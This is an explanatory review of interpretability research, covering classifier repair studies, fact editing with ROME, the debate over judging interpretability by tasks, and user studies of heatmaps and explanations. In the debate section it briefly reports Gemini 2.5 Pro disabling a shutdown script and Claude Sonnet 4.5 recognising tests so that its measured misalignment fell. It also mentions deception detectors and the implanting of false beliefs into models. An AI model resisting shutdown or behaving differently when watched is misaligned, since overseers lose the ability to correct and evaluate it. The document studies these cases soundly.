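Repairing a model can also change what people believe about it, for reasons that have little to do with the model. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people the output of a supposed face detector in three rounds of 30 images. The researchers had prepared all the outputs by hand, with accuracy rising from 70 to 90 per cent, falling from 90 to 70, or staying at 80. Some participants corrected mistakes by drawing or deleting boxes, and believed that the detector learned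 from their corrections between rounds. The rest only judged whether each output was right.

People who corrected the system trusted it less and gave lower estimates of its accuracy than people who did not, whether it had improved, worsened or stayed the same. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that the effort of fixing mistakes made the mistakes easier to remember. The effect was small, and making corrections did not noticeably impair people's ability to notice improvement. Those who saw accuracy rise reported more improvement than those who saw it stay level or fall.

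A successful repair could therefore leave someone with too low an opinion of the repaired model without changing their idea of how it works. But according to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, Smith-Renner and colleagues found in 2020 that when explanations had lowered people's trust by revealing that a model was poor, being able to give feedback restored some of that trust. Honeycutt's participants saw no explanations, which may account for the difference.

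### False cues that nobody suspects

A reader could recognise the newsgroup classifier's faults on sight. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people name a fault. They trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. Before seeing explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the classifier. These answers measure people's account of the model more directly than the word deletions do. But nearly half the students had already suspected snow, all had taken a machine-learning course, and no comparison group answered the questions twice without seeing explanations in between.

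Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when users do not know what to look for. They trained image classifiers to rely on a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and checked that adding the cue to an image changed the classifier's answer. Then 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only some of them knew about the possible false cues. They saw a heatmap, a ranking of human-defined concepts by importance, the most influential training images, or no explanation.

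Among people who had not been warned, the median rating of a faulty classifier was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 without one. The explanations made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the classifier. People shown the influential training images also gave a sound classifier a median rating of 3, so their hesitation doesn't show that they had found the fault. Even among people who had been warned, only those shown the concept ranking rejected the faulty classifier, with a median rating of 2. The ranking can include a false cue only if somebody has thought to test for it.

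The rating depends on people's standards for deployment as well as their understanding, since someone might spot the cue and still consider the classifier good enough. However, Adebayo and colleagues also compared the explanations by computer and reached a similar conclusion. On images without the cue, the explanations of faulty and sound classifiers did not differ enough to reveal the fault reliably. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general this finding is, arguing that some explanations may expose unknown cues. But it also relies on comparing the explanations of faulty and sound models, and a person might not notice a difference that a computer can detect.

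The results of repair experiments depend heavily on which examples people see. Idahl and colleagues made a classifier of film reviews treat the word "movie" as a sign of a positive review. The fault affected fewer than 3.3 per cent of the reviews, so a user who looked at a few random explanations would probably miss it. The researchers criticise experiments that show people only examples containing the fault, because outside the laboratory nobody knows which examples those are. Submodular pick is one way to address this problem, so its advantage in the newsgroup experiment more plausibly came from exposing more faults than from giving workers a better understanding.

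### Repair studies from 2025

It is hard to find a repair study from 2025 or 2026 that scores both people's accounts of a model and the model's improvement. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) had computer science students mark the concepts that an image classifier should not use, but collected no information about the students. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 users corrected what a system had learned from their demonstrations, and its programs became 16.68 per cent more complete on average. Sixteen of the 20 said the system's decision flow was easy to understand, but this was a self-report rather than a test of their understanding. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) scored the accuracy of people's corrections and their trust in the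 model.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) went further towards measuring understanding. Participants could overrule the concepts a model detected in its input. Lay participants became better at recalling the concepts. Experts intervened less often over time, which the study attributes to their forming a mental model. Boredom could also explain the drop. The study cannot rule this out entirely, but notes that lay participants kept intervening when the concepts were wrong.

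The most suggestive result comes from a study of robot teaching rather than classifier repair. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025), some people received feedback based only on the robot's performance, while others received feedback that also took account of what they had intended to teach. Only the second group taught the robot significantly better than the control group. If that carries over to repair, a tool that compares what users meant to change with what they actually changed could help them improve the classifier more than a running accuracy score would. It would also record part of their mental model.

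## Editing facts in a language model when localisation does not predict success

Unlike the crowd workers who repaired a classifier with LIME, researchers who edit facts in language models usually have a theory of how the model works. They claim to know where the model stores a fact, change the weights there, and take a successful edit as a sign that they were right. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) argued this way in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) then tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps in changing it, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

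### Tracing and rewriting one fact

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these lists. Within each layer, an attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward module, or MLP, processes each token separately. Meng and colleagues wanted to know which of these internal states matter when a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times. The figures below are for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completing "The Space Needle is in the city of".

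1. In the clean run, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers save all its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but overwrite one internal state with its saved clean value, then let the remaining layers compute as usual.

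If restoring a state brings "Seattle" back to 0.462, that state has recovered half of what the noise removed. As a fraction, the tracing effect is

(p restored − p corrupted) / (p clean − p corrupted)

which here is 0.461/0.922, or 0.5. In practice, researchers often restore several neighbouring layers together, because one layer's contribution is small.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a smaller model. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name (the "le" of "Needle"), recovered 8.7 of those points. MLPs contributed much more at that token than attention did. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name.

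Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), puts this idea to use. Inside an MLP, a weight matrix W turns one vector, k, into another, v, so that Wk = v. Meng and colleagues treat the matrix as a memory in which k is a key that identifies the subject and v is a value that holds what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first runs short random texts ending in "Space Needle" through the model and averages the keys at the last token. This gives k\*. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the chosen layer outputs it, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". Finally, it replaces W with

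W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Here Λ is a column of numbers, proportional to v\* − Wk\*, that makes W′k\* equal v\*. The matrix C summarises the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and using it keeps changes to the layer's other memories as small as possible. The model's other weights stay the same.

A good edit should also work when the prompt is reworded, and the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more probable than the true one on practically every original prompt and on 96.4 per cent of rewordings. For neighbouring subjects, the true answer remained more probable in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Edits also worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, roughly the locations identified by tracing. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence of an "accurate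 understanding not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how".

### Comparing the two fact by fact

That comparison used averages over many facts. Researchers had relied on such averages when they chose to edit layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers by default. But when Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts individually, many seemed to be located elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If a fact's location matters for editing, a fact that tracing places at layer 17 should be easier to change by editing that layer than a fact that tracing places at layer 5.

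Hase and colleagues edited each fact at nine different layers and measured success with a rewrite score:

(p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. If an edit raises "Paris" from 0.01 to 0.90, it has achieved 0.89 of a possible 0.99, a score of about 0.90. They then compared this score with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer. At layer 6 the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero.

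They also used regression to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The edited layer alone explained 94.7 per cent, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent. The two together explained 94.8 per cent.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably came from failures at the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing problems and methods, where the layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 per cent.

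The other problems were attempts to find some kind of edit for which location would matter. Applied to the Space Needle, the five are:

| Editing problem | What the edit should achieve |
|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Paris" (the original problem) |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject |
| Fact erasure | Make "Seattle" less probable |
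| Fact amplification | Make "Seattle" more probable than it already is |
| Fact forcing | Make the model answer "Seattle" even when noise hides the subject |

Hase and colleagues tried each kind of edit with four methods: ROME, a related method called MEMIT that spreads the change over several layers, and ordinary training restricted to either one layer or five. Knowing a fact's location hardly helped with erasing or amplifying it, although one would expect it to help most there. The clearest relation appeared when they used ordinary training for fact forcing, where tracing explained a further 3 per cent of the variation. Fact forcing has little practical use but resembles tracing most closely. The effect was statistically significant, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer would still have worked better than following the tracing results.

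### What a successful edit is evidence for

ROME's average score at layer 6 was 99 per cent, only slightly higher than at most other layers. Researchers who were wrong about which layer held a particular fact would therefore have edited it successfully nearly as often as researchers who were right. This makes a successful edit weak evidence that the researchers knew where the model stored that fact.

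Other parts of the account have better support. Tracing also pointed to MLPs and the last token of the subject, and ROME works better at that token than at others, although Hase and colleagues note that this evidence again comes from averages. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact, which fits the finding that many layers are equally good places to edit. The conjecture does not explain why edits also succeed in layers far from the middle.

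Hase and colleagues' own explanation is that tracing identifies which states carry information about the Space Needle while the model processes the prompt, whereas successful editing depends on where a change in the weights would alter the answer. Because each layer adds to what earlier layers have computed, a strong enough change at one layer could override information that the model picked up at several others. On this reading, tracing may correctly locate the fact even though the location is no guide to where to edit.

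Fact forcing partly tests this reading. If tracing and editing disagreed only because they used different inputs and aimed at different answers, matching both should have made their results agree, but it increased agreement only slightly. A larger difference remained, since tracing restores a state that the model itself produced, while editing searches for any change to the weights that gives the desired answer. Many such changes may exist, in many parts of the model.

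Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined that possibility for another behaviour, truthfulness. Earlier researchers had searched the 1,024 attention heads (the units that make up attention modules) in a 7-billion-parameter model and found the 16 whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adjusting these heads made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch found that the advantage of these 16 over randomly chosen heads depended on the kind of edit. They confirmed that the original, simple adjustment worked much less well on random heads, which looks like good evidence that the 16 are special. But when they searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads, the random sets did as well as the 16, and about as well as training the whole model. They then tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each sufficient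 on their own, none of which had stood out in the original search.

The original 16 heads had outperformed random heads only because the first kind of edit was poor. So even a controlled experiment can mislead if the intervention favours the places where researchers expected to find something. Wang and Veitch also found that the original heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers instead of what it writes. This gives some support to the idea that editing and localisation answer different questions, though they caution that it is not rigorous evidence. If the idea is right, researchers who dismiss failed edits as evidence against a claim about location cannot use successful edits as evidence for it.

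### Localisation and editing since 2025

Later work has mostly confirmed that facts can be edited without locating each one. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited every fact at every layer of three models. Using one fixed layer for each model and dataset usually worked almost as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. The gap was widest on a dataset of biographies, where GPT-2 XL's accuracy on the edited prompts was 0.89 with the best layer for each fact, 0.83 with the best fixed layer and 0.69 with the layer chosen by tracing. Tracing still chose better layers than chance, so it carries some information about which layer is good for the model as a whole. A fact-by-fact regression that already includes the layer cannot show this.

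Tracing may also be too unstable to assign a fact to one layer. Researchers using *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring such methods, traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how they worded the prompt. This is only an illustration, but if a model gives the same answer to all three wordings, the fact is presumably stored in the same place each time.

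Some results are more favourable to tracing. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, editing layers chosen by tracing beat editing the last three layers on four of five measures. The largest gain, from 70.9 to 75.0, was on a fine-grained test of whether edits generalised. However, the last three layers are a weak baseline, and a fixed layer chosen by trial and error would have been harder to beat. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses tracing more coarsely. It traced the formulas and descriptions of general rules to early layers and worked instances to middle layers, and edited the two groups separately.

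Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give an example of understanding that improved editing. These models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. Tracing identified the same region as in ordinary language models, and edits worked well there, although the best layers for editing overlapped with, but did not match, the layers tracing identified. But edits with longer answers often failed. An edit that changes the footballer Lionel Messi's club to "Inter Miami" has to work both when the two words are blank and when the model has filled in only one. The editing method had prepared the model only for the first case. When Park and Jo included partly filled answers, they recovered most of the lost performance. Their account of how the model generates an answer predicted a specific failure and a remedy, so this success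 is better evidence for the account than an edit that would have worked without it.

Whether an edit counts as a success also depends on how it is tested. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether edited models behave as though the new fact were true. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked models to write code for a smart oven, estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and defend the claim against a critic. A leading method from ROME's family often implanted one aspect of a fact but failed to make the model use it consistently. Training on 40,000 invented documents that took the fact for granted worked much better, except for blatant falsehoods such as a new law of gravity, and it needed no theory of where models store facts. The comparison may disadvantage the ROME-style method, which can only insert a detailed story one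 short sentence at a time.

### The dispute over judging interpretability by tasks

Hase and colleagues concluded that better understanding of a model's inner workings may not always help people change its behaviour. This raises the question of whether interpretability research should aim at understanding or at useful results. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it was giving up its ambition to explain models by reverse-engineering their internal computations and taking a more practical approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) recommend that researchers choose a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that stands in for that goal. These tasks are meant to measure progress towards safety rather than how well anyone understands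 the model, although a task can do both.

The team's main argument is that researchers easily fool themselves. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into components in the hope that people can interpret them. It judged them mainly by how accurately the components reproduced the original activity. The figures improved, but nobody could say what a given improvement meant. Testing the components on tasks was more informative. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built from them would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was largely false.

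Nanda and colleagues also advise trying the simplest method first. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers suppressed this recognition by subtracting a pattern from the model's internal activity, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda and colleagues conclude from this that a very incomplete understanding can be enough.

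In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger Yogesh distinguishes between what researchers learn about a model and whether a chosen metric improves. A method can do well on either and badly on the other. He warns that if funding and attention follow the metric, people will stop treating "we learned something about the model" as a separate question. Work on a model's internals then has to compete with simpler methods that never tried to explain anything, and the research that scores best survives, whether or not it taught anyone how the model works.

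Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that a metric can be gamed. For example, a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now" would do well on a poor test and miss real deception. But they argue that tasks can also test understanding. In auditing games, investigators look for a goal that someone has deliberately trained into a model. More generally, researchers can test a hypothesis by using it to predict what an intervention will do. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read its written reasoning and concluded it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. They predicted that a clearer prompt would fix the problem, and with the new prompt the model always complied.

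This is a good reply to the charge that tasks ignore understanding, but ROME shows that its standard of evidence is too low. Meng and colleagues also had a hypothesis, derived an intervention from it and saw the predicted effect, but that effect was nearly as likely if they were wrong about the layer. The Gemini case has a similar weakness, since a forceful instruction about shutdown might make a model comply even if it had not been confused. Nanda and colleagues' insistence on simple baselines helps here. When editing facts, the obvious baseline is the same edit at another layer, and that comparison revealed the problem.

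In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) defends the original aim on practical grounds. He argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future models may differ greatly from those available for testing. He compares the alternative to fixing broken software by switching settings until it runs. He also argues that ambitious work does get feedback, because researchers can disable everything outside a proposed mechanism and check whether it still reproduces the model's behaviour. A commenter on his post replies that ruling out hidden structure would require holding all the detail of a large model in mind, which no human could do. The commenter adds that if Gao settles for partial explanations that are merely more reliable, it is unclear how his programme differs from the pragmatic one.

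Gerard Boxo makes a related point about simple deception detectors in *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*. People can build them without understanding the model, but they still have to do the work of understanding it when they need to establish that the detector will work. Nanda and colleagues would presumably answer that repeated testing on varied data takes less work than a full explanation. That is true for situations that testers can reproduce, but Gao is concerned with situations they cannot.

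David Bau, one of ROME's creators, objects to the demand that research be useful. In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) recalls that Galileo's telescope impressed the Venetian Senate because it could spot distant ships. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau counts the ROME paper among work that asks basic questions, so in his view its worth does not depend on whether it helps anyone choose a layer to edit. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think that too many already do because they enjoy it. They suggest that researchers explore for a limited period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for an objective test of what they find.

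## Predicting a classifier of curves while naming the wrong rule

Researchers have edited facts in language models while being wrong about where the models stored them. People can also predict a good classifier's outputs without having learned anything about it, though such prediction, called forward simulation, seems a safer test of understanding because somebody with a wrong idea of a model should often mispredict its outputs. If a classifier names the animal in a photograph correctly 95 per cent of the time, anyone who recognises the animals and assumes that the classifier does too will predict its answers with 95 per cent accuracy.

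### Image tasks and prior knowledge

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tried to keep this kind of knowledge out of a comparison of six heatmap methods. They recruited 1,150 people online and gave each of them one of three tasks. The first task used a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the background, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment. The second used a classifier that sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople cannot tell apart by shape. The third used a standard image classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

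In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Most groups saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test, because a heatmap can reveal the classifier's answer. A heatmap that only encoded the answer would let people predict perfectly without learning anything about how the classifier works.

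For the wolves and foxes, Colin and colleagues chose images so that the classifier misclassified half of them. A participant who named the actual animal would match the classifier half the time, which is no better than guessing. For the leaves, they relied on participants not knowing botany.

Heatmaps helped with two of the three tasks. In the last round on wolves and huskies, people who had studied with the best method, Grad-CAM, predicted 84.1 per cent of the answers correctly, compared with 62.9 per cent for people who had seen no heatmaps. On the leaves, people who had studied with the best method scored 86.3 per cent, compared with 78.6 per cent for those without heatmaps. No method significantly improved predictions about the foxes.

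The groups without heatmaps did well enough to suggest that people were still relying on what they could see in the images. Some may have suspected the snow from the start, as nearly half of Ribeiro and colleagues' students did. Comparing groups accounts for this on average, but one person's high score could come from the heatmaps, the images or both.

Colin and colleagues also checked whether the most faithful heatmaps, meaning those that best reflect what drove the model's output, were the most useful. They estimated faithfulness by deleting the pixels that each heatmap ranked highest and measuring how far the classifier's confidence fell. Methods that scored better on this measure did not help people more, and may have helped them less. The researchers suspect that heatmaps fail when people need to know what matters in a region as well as where the region is. A highlighted ear, for example,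 could mean that the classifier relies on the ear's pointed tip or on its broad base. Consistent with this explanation, heatmaps helped least when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. However, the study had only three tasks, and other differences between them could explain the pattern.

Alternatively, faithfulness may help people but the deletion measure may capture it badly. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think so. In the study, 166 people, mostly information technology graduates, each used one of three heatmap methods to judge how often an image classifier would be right. Grad-CAM led to the most accurate judgements, but Guided Backpropagation did best on four of seven mathematical measures. Three of the seven were supposed to measure faithfulness, and no single method scored best on all three. To test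 whether faithfulness helps people, researchers need a classifier whose real reasons they already know.

### Curves with a hidden peak or valley

Gregor Baer and colleagues solved this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by using a fictional classifier. Their 200 participants predicted how an AI would classify curves, but there was no AI, only a program that generated both the curves and the supposed decisions from a simple rule.

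Each curve had 200 points and started as a random walk, a line that drifts up and down by chance. The program then added a bump 30 points wide at a random position. An upward bump, or peak, put the curve in class A, and a downward one, or valley, put it in class B. The random walk had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants could not tell by eye which one had been added. They needed the heatmap, which coloured the part of the curve that the AI had supposedly used to classify it.

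To predict well, a participant had to look at the curve inside the region coloured by the heatmap and learn which shape went with which class. Prior knowledge could not help, because the curves represented nothing in the world and their axes had no labels. The heatmap alone was not enough either, because it showed where the bump was but not which way it went, and the bump's position was unrelated to the class.

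Baer and colleagues defined the correctness of a heatmap as the share of the coloured region that overlapped the bump. One group saw fully correct heatmaps. For three other groups, the researchers shifted the coloured region sideways until the overlap was 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Each group had about 50 people, who made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 test predictions without it.

These participants, unlike Colin's, could still see the heatmaps during the test, because even someone who knew the rule could not have found the bump without them. The score therefore depends on reading the heatmap as well as knowing the rule.

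### Accuracy at four levels of correctness

Average accuracy in the test was 69.0 per cent with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5 per cent with 85 per cent overlap, 54.4 per cent with 70 per cent overlap and 52.5 per cent with 55 per cent overlap. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Baer and colleagues planned five comparisons in advance. For each, they tested whether accuracy fell at all and whether they could rule out a fall of 10 percentage points or more, which is two extra errors in 20 predictions.

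| Overlap compared | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95 per cent confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 against 100 per cent | −6.6 | −14.8 to +1.7 | Inconclusive |
| 70 against 100 per cent | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | Meaningful reduction |
| 55 against 100 per cent | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | Meaningful reduction |
| 70 against 85 per cent | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | Meaningful reduction |
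| 55 against 70 per cent | −1.9 | −7.0 to +3.2 | No meaningful difference |

Here, a reduction is "meaningful" if it is statistically significant and could be as large as 10 points. So the heatmap's correctness does affect people's accuracy, at least when researchers can set it directly, but not at every level. Below 70 per cent, further errors in the heatmap made no meaningful difference because accuracy was already close to chance. It is still unclear whether a small error does any harm, since the data on 85 per cent overlap are compatible with both a loss of nearly 15 points and a slight gain.

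Few people in the fully correct group scored near its average of 69 per cent. Their scores fell into two clusters, one near chance and the other well above it, and 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right. With 70 or 55 per cent overlap, nobody got more than 15. The standard deviations in those two groups were 13.1 and 12.5 points, close to the 11.2 or so expected if everyone had guessed, so most of the variation there was probably luck. Poor heatmaps seem to have prevented people from learning to predict at all, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

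It is less clear why more than half of the participants failed with perfect heatmaps. Six of the 51 described only the heatmap when asked about the AI's rule, and may have paid little attention to the curve underneath. The result also fits Colin and colleagues' suspicion about heatmaps, since even with a perfect one, people still had to work out what mattered in the coloured region.

### Good predictors with a wrong account

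After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Two coders counted a description as correct if it mentioned local peaks or valleys, and as wrong if it named something else, such as the curve's trend, how much it varied or the position of the coloured region. They put people who reported no pattern, or described only the heatmap, in a third category.

| Test score | Named the rule | Named a wrong rule | Named none | Total |
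|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or more out of 20 | 12 | 9 | 2 | 23 |
| 15 or fewer | 2 | 22 | 4 | 28 |

Eleven of the 23 good predictors could not name the rule they were predicting. Luck cannot account for their scores. A guesser with an even chance of getting each of the 20 questions right would score 16 or more about 0.6 per cent of the time. If all 51 people had guessed, the expected number of such scores would have been 0.3.

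The eleven must have learned something about how the coloured part of the curve related to the class, but some may have had a weaker grasp of the task than their scores suggest, because luck could have helped them. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time in the long run has about a 24 per cent chance of getting at least 16 out of 20.

In the fully correct group, 12 of the 14 people who named the rule scored 16 or more (86 per cent), compared with 11 of the 37 who did not name it (30 per cent). A high score was therefore useful but far from conclusive evidence of understanding. A low score was stronger evidence that someone did not understand the rule, since only 2 of the 28 low scorers had named it.

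That no longer held when the heatmaps were slightly wrong. In the group with 85 per cent overlap, 17 people named the rule, but only 8 of them scored 16 or more. The other nine may have understood the rule but done worse on the task because a misplaced heatmap drew their attention to the wrong part of the curve. Or they may have understood less than their answers suggested, since a brief mention of "peaks" counted as correct.

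### Shortcuts, missing words and coding errors

Baer and colleagues suggest that some people who predicted well had learned to use the heatmap without forming an accurate idea of the AI's rule. For instance, someone might notice that curves that climb at the start of the coloured region usually belong to class A. This shortcut would work well because a peak begins with a climb, and the person might sincerely report that the AI looks at the trend. In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks describe similar cases from psychology experiments with a hidden rule. Participants often rely on "micro-rules" of their own or on similarity to earlier examples, so being unable to state the experimenter's rule does not show that they are following it unconsciously.

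The wording of the question also matters, because it asked participants what the AI used rather than what they used themselves. Somebody could have looked for peaks but assumed that an AI would do something more sophisticated, such as measuring how much the whole curve varied. That person would have a workable way to predict the AI but a wrong mental model of it, so their success would clearly not show understanding.

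Alternatively, people may have known the rule but been unable to describe it, much as the sugar factory's managers could control output before they could explain how. Baer and colleagues point out that abstract curves are hard to describe. But "peak" and "valley" are everyday words, and 12 of the good predictors did describe the pattern. People who couldn't describe it might also be expected to report no pattern, yet only two good predictors did, while nine described something else. Some of the nine may have felt obliged to give an answer. Asking participants to draw a typical curve from each class would have tested their knowledge without requiring them to put it into words.

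The coding could also be at fault. The two coders gave the same code to 173 of the 200 answers (86.5 per cent) before discussing their disagreements. If they made random mistakes independently and at the same rate, each miscoded about 7 per cent of the answers, which would affect only one or two of the 23 good predictors. However, this estimate does not account for answers that misled both coders. If a participant wrote "trend" but meant the rise and fall of a peak, both would have marked the answer wrong.

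Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, explains why such errors matter whenever researchers select people by one score and then examine another. If two measures are imperfectly correlated, people with extreme scores on the first will on average have less extreme scores on the second. This happens even if both measures depend on the same underlying knowledge, and it also affects yes-or-no measures. A group selected for excellent predictions will therefore tend to look less impressive when judged by its descriptions, so the mismatch alone cannot prove that predicting and describing draw on separate kinds of knowledge.

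Still, if all 23 good predictors had known the rule, nearly half would have had to describe it wrongly, which seems unlikely for such a simple rule. Shortcuts or mistaken beliefs about the AI more likely explain most of the nine wrong answers, though the experiment cannot show which applied to whom. Test curves that climb into the coloured region and then drop into a valley would catch people who relied on the climb.

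### What participants thought they understood

Participants also rated their own understanding. In the fully correct group, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the groups with 70 and 55 per cent overlap, 40 and 37 per cent agreed, about 38 people in total. Only six people in those two groups had named the rule, so at least 32 thought they understood the AI but had not named its rule. They could not predict it well either, since nobody in those groups scored more than 15 out of 20.

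Baer and colleagues found that ratings tracked accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. In that group, five ratings of the explanations, including how well people felt they understood the AI, had correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 with accuracy. In the other groups, most of the correlations were near zero. This is unsurprising in the two weakest groups, where accuracy was mostly luck and so no rating could have tracked it. The group with 85 per cent overlap is more informative, because some people in it predicted well and most of its correlations were still near zero. But with about 50 people per group, each correlation is uncertain by nearly 0.3 in either direction, so the difference between groups needs to be replicated.

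*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and concluded that explanations make people feel they understand a model better, but have mixed effects on how well they do in tests of understanding. One possible reason is that many explanations cover only one prediction at a time and leave users to work out how the model behaves in general. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues) examined whether non-technical users then overestimate what they know.

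Technical training does not seem to prevent the problem. After reading instructions and working through two examples, 96 per cent of participants in Kares and colleagues' experiment agreed that they had a good understanding of how to evaluate a classifier with heatmaps. Participants were then wrong about 37 to 40 per cent of images, depending on the heatmap method, when they judged whether the classifier would be right. Their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the classifier did not differ significantly between the three methods, so an opinion survey would have missed the advantage that Grad-CAM gave them in judging the classifier.

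## Predicting an AI compared with using or steering it: meals and hotel reviews

The curve experiment tested only whether people could predict the AI. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* treats this ability as a minimal requirement, but acknowledges that it may not improve how well people and an AI perform together. If predicting an AI were a good substitute for other tasks, an explanation that helped people predict it would also help them use or steer it. Two experiments from 2020 and 2021 tested this by giving people more than one task on the same kind of system.

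### Judging the fat in a meal

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of 24 plates of food. For each plate, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients. The researchers made it wrong about six of the plates.

They explained its judgements in two styles. The example-based style showed people photographs of four other plates that the AI treated as similar, and the ingredient-based style listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Either style could reveal a mistake. For a plate of churros with chocolate, the examples were of sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and for a plate of apples and beets, the list included avocado and bacon.

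In the prediction version, 183 people saw each plate's true fat content and an explanation, then predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision version, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw only the AI's answer, and 65 saw its answer with an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues count the decision version as application-grounded in Doshi-Velez and Kim's classification. Everyone who received explanations, in either version, saw 12 plates with each style of explanation.

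| Result | Examples | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions, all plates | 64% | 64% |
| Correct predictions, faulty explanations | 40% | 41% |
| People preferring this style | 62% | 38% |
| **Deciding with the AI's help** | | |
| Correct decisions, AI right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions, AI wrong | 63% | 48% |
| People preferring this style | 37% | 63% |

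People who predicted what the AI would do preferred the examples and trusted them more, while people who made decisions with its help preferred the ingredient lists and trusted those more. Both differences were significant, and Buçinca and colleagues found both again when they repeated the experiments.

The two styles tied for prediction and scored almost the same for decisions overall, but people who saw examples corrected more of the AI's mistakes. The prediction scores did not show this advantage, although it rests on only three plates per person in each style. Oddly, a designer going by people's preferences would have chosen examples after the prediction version but the other style after the more realistic one.

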